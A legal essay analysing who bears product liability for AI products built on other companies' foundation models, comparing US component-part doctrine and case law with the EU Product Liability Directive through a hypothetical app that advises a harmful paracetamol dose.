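# Who is the manufacturer of an AI product? Component suppliers, fine-tuning and open-weight models in product liability law

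## How AI products are built from other companies' models, and what product liability asks

Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. It developed around physical goods, whose manufacturers are usually easy to identify because they have a factory and put their name on the box. The manufacturer of an AI product is harder to identify. The company that sells a health app, for example, often uses a model trained by another developer, sometimes after a third firm has adapted it. When the app does harm, each company can blame the others.

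### From the training run to the user

A foundation model is trained on broad data, and others can adapt it to many uses. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. The organisation that trains and releases it is the upstream developer. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numerical parameters, until the model can predict a very large body of text, images or code well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The resulting model can answer questions about tax law or drug doses, although its developer may not have built it for either purpose.

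A downstream firm adapts the foundation model or builds it into its own product. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples to change its weights and therefore its behaviour. Or it may leave the weights unchanged and have software engineers write standing instructions that go to the model with every question, connect the model to documents it can search, add filters that check its answers, and design the screen on which the answers appear. These choices matter a good deal for safety, since a model that is harmless in an app that checks every figure can be dangerous in one without such checks.

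### What the upstream developer can still see, change or withdraw

Many businesses use a model through an interface, while the weights stay on the upstream developer's servers. The downstream firm's software sends questions over the internet and receives answers, and the developer can log both unless its contract forbids it. The developer can also retrain the model, add a filter or retire an old version, which affects every product that depends on the model. It can cut off a customer within minutes. But it seldom sees more of the app than the text sent and received, so its logs usually don't show whether the app checked an answer for safety before the user saw it.

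With paid customisation, the weights stay with the upstream developer, but the customer can alter them. The downstream firm uploads its training examples, and the developer fine-tunes the model on its own machines and hosts the new version for that customer. In a large contract, the developer's engineers may help to pick the examples or test the result. The developer can therefore inspect the data before training and the traffic afterwards, though it may only screen them automatically. It can also refuse the job or switch the version off. Repairing the customised version is harder because it is built on older weights, and a correction to the foundation model does not reach it until someone repeats the fine-tuning.

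With an open-weight model, the developer gives up nearly all of this. Anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and change them, whether or not the code and data are public. The developer sees download counts at best. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. If it takes the original down, copies remain on other sites and private disks. A licence can forbid uses such as medical advice, but the developer has to discover a breach before it can act.

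### Negligence, strict liability and defect

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the maker took less care than a reasonable company in its position would have, for example by testing too little or ignoring a complaint. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to show carelessness, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Suppose a bottle of soda explodes in a customer's hand. Proof that the bottler had the best inspection line in the industry could defeat a negligence claim, but not a strict liability claim. The Supreme Court of California adopted strict liability for products in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* in 1963, and most other US states followed.

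Defenders of the rule usually argue that the customer cannot find out what happened inside the factory, and that the manufacturer can insure against accidents and spread the cost over its prices. The first argument is also fairly strong for AI, because a person using a health app cannot find out how the training data was chosen.

Liability still requires a defect, and US law distinguishes three kinds. The usual definitions come from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. A design defect affects every unit. It exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. (Courts in some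 states ask instead, or as well, whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.) A warning defect exists when the maker omitted reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced the risk. Only liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict. The tests for design and warning defects are close to negligence, because the court must decide whether a different design or a better warning would have been reasonable.

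AI models fit awkwardly into this scheme. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so there is no close equivalent of the cracked bottle, and a claimant will probably have to argue defective design. No engineer designed the wrong answer, which came out of training, but the claimant still has to name the alternative design that would have prevented it. Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, argues in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) that traditional products have static conditions a court can examine, whereas products with AI components exhibit behaviour. She proposes a new category of "risk management defects" for products with AI components.

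A US court must first accept that software is a product, and courts still disagree about this. Duffourc's example, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, is an online gambling application that was a product in one state but not in another. Part of the disagreement comes from an older distinction between things and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eaten poisonous ones. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability because their complaint was about the information in the book. More recently, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go forward.

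### The European Directive

EU legislation has settled whether software is a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the Directive, replaces a 1985 law and imposes liability without fault. Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of "product". Recital 13, part of the explanatory preamble, adds AI systems and covers software however it is delivered, including as a cloud service. Information is not a product under the recital, which gives as examples the content of media files and e-books, and mere source code.

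That exclusion matters for a product that gives advice. Krone, an Austrian newspaper publisher, was sued after its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. The seller of an advice app could argue that its wrong answers are the same sort of information, but this argument is probably weak because an app composes each answer by running, and recital 13 of the EU's text refers to software "causing damage through its execution". No court can have ruled on this under the EU's text yet, because its rules start only on 9 December 2026.

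Article 4(10) defines a manufacturer broadly, as anyone who develops, manufactures or produces a product, has one designed or made, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their own name or trademark on it. Recital 13 adds that the law should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that sells another firm's chatbot under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer even if it wrote none of the code. The European Union's definition also allows a product to have more than one manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and a firm that makes a substantial modification can become a manufacturer too.

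The Directive has a single test for defects, whereas American law distinguishes three kinds. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under recital 30, courts judge this by what the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the particular victim expected. They must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after sale. Two recitals are especially relevant to AI. Under one, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so an app that is dangerous to use without a doctor's advice is still defective even if it tells users to ask a doctor. Under the other, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the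 harm that behaviour causes.

The court must also choose the date at which to judge the product, which can depend on how the model is supplied. Normally it is the day the product went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, it is the day that control ends, and under Article 4(5) the ability to supply software updates is enough for control. A developer that serves its model through an interface can update it for as long as the service runs. It is less clear whether a developer that has published its weights keeps control, since it can offer a new version but cannot install it.

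The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the European Union's rules make this easier. Once her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that it is likely. Recital 48's examples of such complexity include machine learning and a claim that would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability under the development risk defence, by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

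Only natural persons can claim, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6. These are death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. The Directive does not cover pure economic loss, meaning money lost without such damage, or a privacy breach or discrimination on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in a French trade publication, applies this to AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. Victims of such losses must rely on contract or other national rules.

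### When the rules start, and where

The directive's original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 law still applied to those placed on it before that date. Read literally, neither law covered a product placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in May, changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026", which closed the gap.

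Products already on the market stay under the old rules, unless a later substantial modification makes them new products. Different parts of a single AI product may therefore fall under different rules. For example, the old rules may cover a foundation model released in the summer of 2026, while the new rules cover an app built on it in 2027.

A directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states had to have in force by 9 December. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

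Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). The law applies from 9 December and is the first full overhaul of German product liability since 1989, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on a German technology site. Austria is late. Consultation on its draft closed on 12 November, and Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Sweden will also miss the date if it keeps to its plan. The responsible parliamentary committee backed a law meant to apply from 1 January 2027, with the vote planned for 25 November, according to the parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

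The delay matters because a private person cannot normally rely on a directive directly against a company. In a state without a new law, the court will apply the old one, reading it in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows. Whether an app is a product may remain arguable there for some time. Laws will also differ slightly among the states that met the deadline. The Directive generally forbids stricter or milder national rules, but it gives states some choice over the development risk defence, which Finland will continue to exclude and Germany retains, as Reed Smith noted.

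### A harmful dose

In a hypothetical case, Company A trains a foundation model. Company B fine-tunes it to give health advice and supplies the result to other businesses. Company C builds B's version into an app and sells it to the public under its own name. A woman with back pain asks the app how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, she may take in a day. The app answers eight grams, twice the usual maximum for an adult. She follows the advice for several days and suffers serious liver damage.

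Any of the three companies could have caused the error. A's model may have given the same wrong figure before B fine-tuned it, and the fine-tuning didn't correct it. Or A's model may have answered correctly until B trained it on examples that contained a wrong maximum, which the model learned. In a third scenario, both models usually give the right dose but occasionally produce a wrong one, as language models do. B told its customers in its documentation to compare every dose with a standard drug table before showing it to a user, but C released the app without that check.

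These facts leave open how A supplied its model to B. A may have offered access through an interface, run the fine-tuning for B as a paid service, or published the weights for anyone to download.

The woman with the damaged liver can't tell the three versions apart, because she saw only one sentence on a screen. To distinguish them, someone would have to put her question to A's original model many times, then to B's version, and then read C's code. If A offered the model only through an interface and has since retired that version, A may be the only company that can still test the original model.

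## When the supplier of a component or raw material is liable

In the paracetamol case, companies A and B each supplied something that went into another company's product. American courts have dealt with such suppliers for decades, mostly makers of machine parts, chemicals and plastics, under the component-part doctrine. Section 5 of the Restatement, the usual statement of the doctrine, makes a commercial supplier of a component liable in two situations. In the first, the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. In the second, which can arise even if the component is sound, the supplier substantially participates in integrating it into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. A supplier outside both situations is not liable, even if the finished product is dangerous and could not exist without its part.

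In California, the claimant has to prove that one of the two exceptions applies, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a standard jury instruction. Lawyers nevertheless often call the doctrine a defence.

### A sound press in an unsafe line

*Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, decided by the Tennessee Supreme Court in 2001, arose from an accident at a Sharp factory in Memphis that made microwave ovens. Komatsu had supplied the presses that stamped the metal sheets. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam across the front that stopped the line when anything broke it. But the layout put a robot inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. In September 1996, McArthur Davis reached in to clear scrap. A colleague restarted the line from the master control panel, and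 the press crushed Davis's hand, costing him three fingers and half his thumb.

Davis sued Komatsu and also Orii, whose engineers had drawn the layout to Sharp's specifications. Orii settled. Davis's own expert said he was criticising the line, not the press as a stand-alone machine, and a federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. The federal appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the state recognised the component-part doctrine. The Tennessee court answered that it did, and adopted section 5 and its official comment e. It did not decide whether Komatsu was liable.

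Under comment e, a supplier substantially participates if the product's maker invites it to design a component specifically for that product, or to help change the product's design so that the component fits. A supplier also participates if it plays a substantial role in choosing the component that best serves the product. Building a component to the buyer's specifications is not enough on its own, and neither is providing technical services or advice about the component. A Komatsu technician installed the presses at Sharp's factory, which looks like an ordinary technical service. Orii designed the layout, so it would have found it much harder to deny substantial participation.

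Knowing about the danger does not count as participation either. The Tennessee judges relied on an earlier case in which a foundry installed a furnace with an open pit around it and a worker fell in. The furnace's manufacturer had known of the installation plans but had not drawn them up, and it was not liable.

### Raw materials and expert buyers

Courts apply the same doctrine to raw materials. In the California Court of Appeal's *Artiglio v. General Electric Co* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued General Electric (GE), which had sold the silicone to the implant maker, McGhan. They argued that GE was negligent in not passing on what it knew about the material's dangers. GE shipped the ingredients in drums and pails, and a drum and a pail together made enough gel for 880 implants. It used the same chemical building block in products for makers of bed pads, circuit boards and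 food additives. In its shipping papers, GE told every buyer to test whether the material suited the buyer's purpose.

The court considered four factors: whether the material was inherently dangerous, whether the buyer substantially changed it, whether the supplier helped design the end product, and whether the end product's manufacturer could discover and disclose the hazards. All four favoured GE. Other manufacturers used its silicone safely, and McGhan had to cook it into gel and shells before it became an implant. GE's staff had discussed specifications and problems with the implant makers fairly regularly, but GE did not control the design, testing or labelling of the implants. The implant makers were experts and had their own legal duty to investigate.

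Under the sophisticated-purchaser rule, a supplier need not warn an expert buyer that a component is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose, because the buyer can be expected to find that out. The rule is narrower for materials that are hazardous in themselves. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), which concerned raw asbestos, California's highest court held that the supplier must either warn its immediate buyer or sell to one that knows or should know of the specific danger. The supplier must also reasonably rely on that buyer to warn people further down the chain, as Advocate (2017), a magazine for trial lawyers, explains.

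In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court set a further limit on the doctrine. Flavio Ramos worked in a metal foundry and developed a lung disease, which he blamed on fumes from molten metal and dust from plaster, sand and limestone. The suppliers relied on *Artiglio*, but the court refused to apply the doctrine because Ramos alleged that the materials themselves had injured him while he used them as the suppliers intended, not that a finished product had.

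A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public therefore can't call the model a mere component. *Ramos* may also matter when an app is little more than an interface to someone else's model. The app is still a separate product, but the less its seller adds, the easier it is to argue that the model injured the user directly.

### Sand, a valve or a purpose-built part

In the silicone case, the California Court of Appeal quoted a federal court's statement that suppliers of "versatile materials like chains, valves, sand gravel, etc." cannot become experts in every product that might contain them. Foundation models are at least as versatile, but they differ from one another in ways that take months to discover, whereas sand varies little between suppliers and a buyer can check it with a sieve. The Judicial Council of California notes that the state's highest court has not decided whether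 the defence covers only interchangeable goods, so a model developer there cannot be sure that it applies.

A foundation model is more like a valve, which engineers design and which goes into many kinds of machine. But a valve that bursts below its rated pressure is defective whatever machine it is in, and a foundation model has no comparable rating. B, however, built its health model for one purpose, so a court can ask whether the model is safe for giving health advice, as it would with any purpose-built part.

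For A's model, the court has to decide what a defect "in itself" could mean in something with no single use. Two older examples, which the Californian judges also quoted, help to answer this. A seller of raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic remains liable even though the buyer roasts and packs them. A maker of pig iron probably isn't liable when the iron proves unsuitable for a child's tricycle. Some flaws in a model are like the arsenic. If A's model gives eight grams of paracetamol a day as a safe dose to anyone who asks, the answer is dangerous in any product that passes it on to users. A model that is usually right, but not reliable enough to give medical advice without a check, is more like the pig iron.

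Even for a flaw like the arsenic, an American claimant will usually need to show a reasonable alternative design. Showing one is harder for a general model than for a valve, because retraining that corrects one answer can make others worse, and a court would have to weigh the effects across many uses. A's own documents might narrow the question, because if A advertised the model for health apps, a court could judge the model by that use.

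*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) objects more fundamentally that the doctrine assumes component and product remain conceptually separate after integration, whereas downstream uses of general-purpose AI change the product itself. I think this overstates the difference. Silicone can't be recovered from an implant in the form in which it was supplied either, and McGhan's processing counted in GE's favour. The real difficulty is errors that appear only in combination, as when A's model and B's training examples each pass every test but the fine-tuned model still gives a wrong dose. Neither supplier has then clearly delivered a defective component, and A's liability would depend on how far it took part in combining them.

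Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, uses these doctrines to propose principles for AI in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*. She divides the work on an AI system into programming, fine-tuning and implementation. She argues that courts should consider the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, and the context in which the system operates. They should also ask whether a supplier should have foreseen the specific uses and risks, and how far each company participated in the harmful outcome.

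Most of these factors have a counterpart in the silicone case, but foreseeability is harder to match. The Californian judges relied on jaw-implant cases in which courts had held that it was irrelevant whether a supplier could foresee the finished product's risks. If foreseeability counts, A is more exposed to liability than GE was, because any developer of a general chatbot can foresee questions about painkillers. In a separate report for Mozilla (2025), Botero Arcila proposes fault-based liability shared along the chain as the baseline, with easier proof for claimants and stricter rules in some cases.

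### Whether developers can vet their customers' products

One argument for protecting suppliers is that they cannot examine every product their customers build. A federal appeals court, in a passage the Tennessee Supreme Court quoted, warned that without this protection suppliers would have to hire machine design experts to scrutinise systems they had no role in developing. Another court added that the expense and the loss of innovation would outweigh the benefit of giving claimants "an additional pocket". The other argument is that the company assembling the product is better placed to make it safe, because it chooses the parts and knows what the product is for.

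The first premise is still true of a developer with thousands of business customers, if vetting means reading each customer's code. But a developer can test its own model once for common dangers, which benefits every customer, and large developers say they do this. When the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, the company answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and had kept testing afterwards. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the answer as typical of developers' defence that they took reasonable precautions. A developer that relies on such tests can hardly claim that it had no means of discovering the danger. Its usage rules are evidence too, since a rule against unsupervised medical advice shows that it foresaw that use. If it also logs the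 questions its customers' apps send, it may notice thousands of people asking about drug doses.

The developer still can't tell from any of this whether a particular app checks its answers, so the premise about the assembler partly holds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction in discussing EU regulation. Model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources, while the companies that build and deploy systems know the context better. Some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, can be reduced more reliably by changing the model than by asking every customer to add a safeguard. Either company might be better placed to prevent a wrong maximum dose, since A can correct the fact for everyone, while C can compare the answer with a drug table for very little money.

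A good argument against giving too much weight to a developer's tests and monitoring is that, if they count against the developer, it has a reason to do less of both. Ramakrishnan argues that tort liability already discourages companies from investigating risks, because the results can help claimants prove causation and the company's knowledge of the risks. A court can reduce this problem by asking what tests a reasonable developer would have run, so that a company gains nothing by avoiding them.

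### Google and Character.AI

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida became the first court to apply these ideas to the alleged supplier of a large language model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it to the public, and they left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. According to the complaint, the model underlying the app was "invented and initially built at Google", and Google later supplied the cloud computing on which it ran. Google asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had neither supplied a component of the app nor substantially participated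 in integrating one into it.

The judge used the two-route test, citing a Florida case that follows section 5. Garcia could not succeed merely by showing that Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. The judge compared this to an earlier case in which a generic drug manufacturer had copied a brand-name drug's label, which did not make the brand-name companies component suppliers. This limit is important for AI because a laboratory that publishes a research paper does not become a supplier to everyone who builds a model from it.

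But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development. The judge held that she had sufficiently alleged a claim against Google as a component supplier. On Google's participation, the judge relied on the allegation that the app needed Google's cloud service and specialised chips and "wouldn't be a product" without them.

That reasoning fits badly with comment e, which the judge did not discuss. Under the comment, technical services alone are not enough, and supplying something the app needs, such as electricity, is different from taking part in its design. The judge distinguished an earlier case about car seats, whose manufacturer had designed them together with the carmaker Saturn and still had not substantially participated in integrating them. Yet designing seats with the carmaker seems closer to product design than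 renting out processors. The judge did find, on a separate claim that Google had aided wrongdoing, that Google allegedly catered its services to Character Technologies' specific needs. That would matter under comment e if Google's engineers had helped to decide how the chatbot behaved. The alleged contribution of AI technology to the app's design is a much stronger ground.

The judge only refused to dismiss the claim, and at that stage she had to accept Garcia's factual allegations as true. Google denied them, telling Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component part of it. *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, still concludes from the ruling that the entire AI supply chain could end up in court.

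The allegations were never tested at trial. In July 2025 the court declined to certify the ruling for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The agreement included Google and the two founders, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

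### Component makers under the Directive

In the EU, the maker of a finished product is liable for damage from a defective component if it integrated the component or agreed to the integration. Under Article 8(1) of the Product Liability Directive, the component's maker is also liable if the defective component made the product defective. Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can recover the full amount from either. The company that pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. A contract between the companies can't reduce what they owe the injured person, but it can affect their claims against each other. For instance, the maker of a finished product can waive its claim against a supplier of defective software that was a small enterprise when it put the software on the market.

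A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A model that an app reaches through an interface very probably qualifies, and cloud computing may too. The product's dependence on the service, which impressed the Florida judge, therefore has a clearer role in Europe. Showing that something is a component helps the claimant, but the component must also be defective.

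The Directive has no separate rule for a supplier that delivers a sound component and then helps to build it into an unsafe product. A claimant would have to argue that the supplier also developed the product and is therefore one of its manufacturers. Under Article 11(1)(f), the supplier of a defective component escapes liability if it proves that the product's defectiveness is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. This defence resembles the American protection for suppliers, but the supplier has to prove it, whereas in California the claimant has to prove an exception.

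### The wrong dose under American and European law

C sold the finished app and is the easiest company to sue under both systems, assuming the American court treats the app as a product. Whether the woman with the damaged liver can also recover from A or B is a harder question, and it matters a great deal if C has no money.

Suppose A's model already gave the figure of eight grams before B fine-tuned it. In the United States, the claimant would argue that the model was itself defective, like the contaminated coffee beans, and propose a reasonable alternative, such as training it not to give doses above the usual maximum. A would reply that B was a specialist and chose to use a general model for health advice. That reply is good if the model was merely unsuited to medicine, but weak if it repeated a plainly dangerous falsehood to everyone. B is in a worse position than A because it sold a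 model specifically for health advice that gave a dangerous dose. In the EU, all three companies could be jointly liable. A would have difficulty establishing the defence under Article 11(1)(f), since the wrong figure came from its own model and not from C's design.

If B's training examples introduced the error, A supplied a sound component, so European law would give her no claim against A as a component maker. In American law, A's liability would depend on what it did for B. Running B's examples through a standard fine-tuning service looks like a technical service under comment e. If A's engineers chose the examples or helped decide how the model should answer questions about doses, A may have substantially participated, and she could recover from it even though its original model was sound. B and C could be liable under both systems.

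The result is least certain if both models were usually right and C left out the drug-table check that B had recommended. An American court could well find that B's model was sound when used as instructed and that C's design made the app defective. A would have an even stronger case than B, unless A had helped to design the app. In the EU, B would have to prove under Article 11(1)(f) that the defect was attributable to C's design. The claimant would answer that a health model which sometimes doubles the maximum dose is defective even with a warning. If the court agreed with her and rejected B's defence, C's omission would not reduce what B owed her, and B would have to pay the full amount if C were bankrupt.

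## When fine-tuning makes someone else the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2) of the European Union's Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product can become "a manufacturer" of it, but no article releases the original manufacturer at that point. A may argue that the health model is now solely B's responsibility because Company B changed the weights of A's model before selling the result, but A would still need a defence of its own. The most likely one is Article 11(1)(c), which requires A to prove that the defect probably didn't exist when it placed its own model on the market.

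B is probably a manufacturer however the first question is answered, because it developed a health model and supplies it as its own product. The rule on modification matters more to a contractor that fine-tunes a hospital's copy of a model and hands it back under A's name. That contractor could argue that it has not "developed" a product by adjusting one, since recital 39 exempts companies whose repairs and other operations fall short of a substantial modification. B will find it hard to make that argument about a model it sells for a new purpose, and harder if it sells the model under its own brand.

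### The test in the Directive

Article 8(2) applies when someone substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home and never supplies it commercially is therefore outside the rule. Under Article 4(18), the product must also have been on the market or in service before the change. If A had already released its model in the EU, B easily meets these conditions on supply and timing. The remaining questions are whether B's modification was substantial and whether it was outside A's control.

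Under Article 4(18), if product safety law sets a threshold for a substantial modification, that threshold applies. If it sets none, a change is substantial when it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also raises the level of risk, adds a hazard or turns an existing hazard into one of a different kind. Recital 39 is looser, because a change to the intended functions or to the risk profile is enough by itself, even if the manufacturer foresaw it. The article prevails, since a recital can help to interpret a provision but cannot override it.

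Lawyers can already disagree about which product safety law to use. The EU's general rules for consumer products have a test much like the Directive's fallback, but they don't expressly mention software. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, has its own definition, which covers a change that was not planned for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should prevail because it is the more specific law. The Directive and the AI Act would then share the same concept. But the AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so a general-purpose model normally has none, and Hacker and Holweg have to apply the definition to models by analogy. A court that rejected the analogy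 would probably use the consumer rules or the Directive's fallback.

B changed the purpose of A's model from general assistance to health advice, which meets the first half of the fallback test unless A had foreseen the change. The second half is easy to meet if B's examples taught the model a wrong maximum dose. It is harder to meet if fine-tuning made the model more accurate. Suppose the rate of wrong doses fell from two in a thousand answers to one in a thousand, but ten times as many people asked about doses because B's customers advertised health advice. The model would then give five times as many wrong doses, even though each answer was less likely to be wrong. The Directive doesn't specify whether the "level of risk" is the rate of wrong doses or the total number.

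### Unaffected parts and the ten-year limit

Under Article 11(1)(g), a modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. The rule works well for a refurbished bicycle, because a workshop that fits an electric motor should not have to pay when the original saddle post snaps.

A neural network has no separate part comparable to a saddle post. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, and no identifiable group of weights contains the maximum dose of paracetamol. Some methods that need less computing power leave the original weights alone and train a small additional set, known as an adapter, but each answer still depends on both sets. A modifier would probably have to persuade the court to treat a behaviour as a "part". It could then show that the original model gave the same wrong dose equally often. B may not have this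 defence, because it exists only for a person who counts as a manufacturer through modification. If B is liable as the developer of its own product, it is also liable for a defective model that it chose to build in.

Modifying a product also affects how long people can claim compensation. This right normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, unless the injured person has already sued. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period when the changed product becomes available. If A released its model in January 2027 and B released the health version in January 2031, claims over B's version could continue until January 2041. A would argue that claims over its original model still end in 2037, which seems right if B made the change independently. Ordinary updates don't restart the period. But under recital 40, a system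 that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly available when the change happens, so a new period could begin without a new release.

### Changes the developer foresaw

The foresight condition makes sense for a machine with a few expected adaptations. But the developer of a foundation model expects thousands, and A's risk assessment may well list health advice among them. On a literal reading, B's change of purpose would then not be a substantial modification. This hardly matters to B, which is probably a manufacturer anyway, but the hospital's contractor could escape liability because of an assessment it had never read. A more thorough assessment by A could therefore leave the injured patient with fewer companies to sue.

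A narrower reading of the condition avoids most of this difficulty. The condition concerns the particular change in performance, purpose or type, and a developer that merely acknowledges that customers may fine-tune its model has not foreseen a health adviser that recommends twice the maximum dose. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, doubt that upstream developers can predict the risks of every possible modification, which is a good reason not to treat a general warning as foresight. The difficulty remains where A's assessment discussed medical fine-tuning in detail, including the danger of wrong doses. A court could still hold that A foresaw a competent health model and not a badly trained one, but the wording of the condition doesn't clearly support that distinction.

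### Whether a licence amounts to consent

The requirement that the modification take place outside the manufacturer's control causes more trouble. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it performs a modification itself or "authorises or consents to" one by someone else. The definition expressly includes substantial modifications. Most licences for open-weight models allow users to change the model, and on a literal reading that permission is authorisation.

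B would then not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), because its change took place within A's control. A would also lose the defence that the defect arose later, since Article 11(2)(d) removes it where the defect is due to a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A could therefore be liable for a mistake in training examples it had never seen. If A had foreseen the change, the modification would not be substantial, but A might still lose the defence. Article 11(2)(b) also removes it for defects due to software within the manufacturer's control, and a claimant could describe the fine-tuned weights as such software.

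The opposing reading relies on recital 18, under which a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another company's component merely by making integration technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. A would argue that the same applies to publishing weights that others can change. The recital supports this argument only partly, because that sentence concerns integrating and connecting components, not modifying the product, and because a licence expressly permits changes, which is more than making them technically possible.

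The recitals' examples help A more. They include an appliance maker that agrees to another company's updates for its appliance, and a television presented as including a third party's video app. In both, the manufacturer has accepted a particular addition to its product. A public licence, by contrast, is addressed to everyone, and A may not know that B exists. Another argument is that copying and adapting software generally requires a copyright licence, whereas a car's owner can fit a different engine without one. If that licence counted as consent, software companies would be liable for their customers' alterations in circumstances where carmakers would not. A court should therefore probably require consent to a more specific modification, but no court has decided the point.

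A's position is much weaker if it ran the fine-tuning as a paid service, because it then modified the model on its own machines and kept the ability to update the result. Either is enough for control under Article 4(5). Even if the original model was a sound component, the woman with the damaged liver could argue that A helped to produce the defective version. A might not be able to defend itself by saying that it followed B's instructions. That defence, in Article 11(1)(f), is only for component makers, and it isn't clear that A would qualify if the court treated it as a manufacturer of the fine-tuned model.

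### The AI LEAD Act

American courts have long considered changes made to a product after sale. Under the Restatement's 1965 edition, which many states still follow, strict liability applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal rule for AI.

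The bill distinguishes developers from deployers, who use or operate an AI system for themselves or for others. A deployer becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use and thereby causes harm. A modification is substantial if the deployer deliberately changes the system's purpose, use, function or design in a way that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated when the system left its control. A change that only reduces risk doesn't count. A use that the developer intended is neither modification nor misuse. If the developer specified no intended use, the court would infer one from the target market and how the system was distributed.

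The bill's definition is narrower than the Directive's in one respect. It excludes changes that the developer authorised or could reasonably have anticipated, whereas the Directive's fallback test excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw in its own risk assessment. A developer that offers fine-tuning to anyone has presumably authorised a wide range of changes. The bill's definition is broader in another respect, because it does not require the change to make the system more dangerous.

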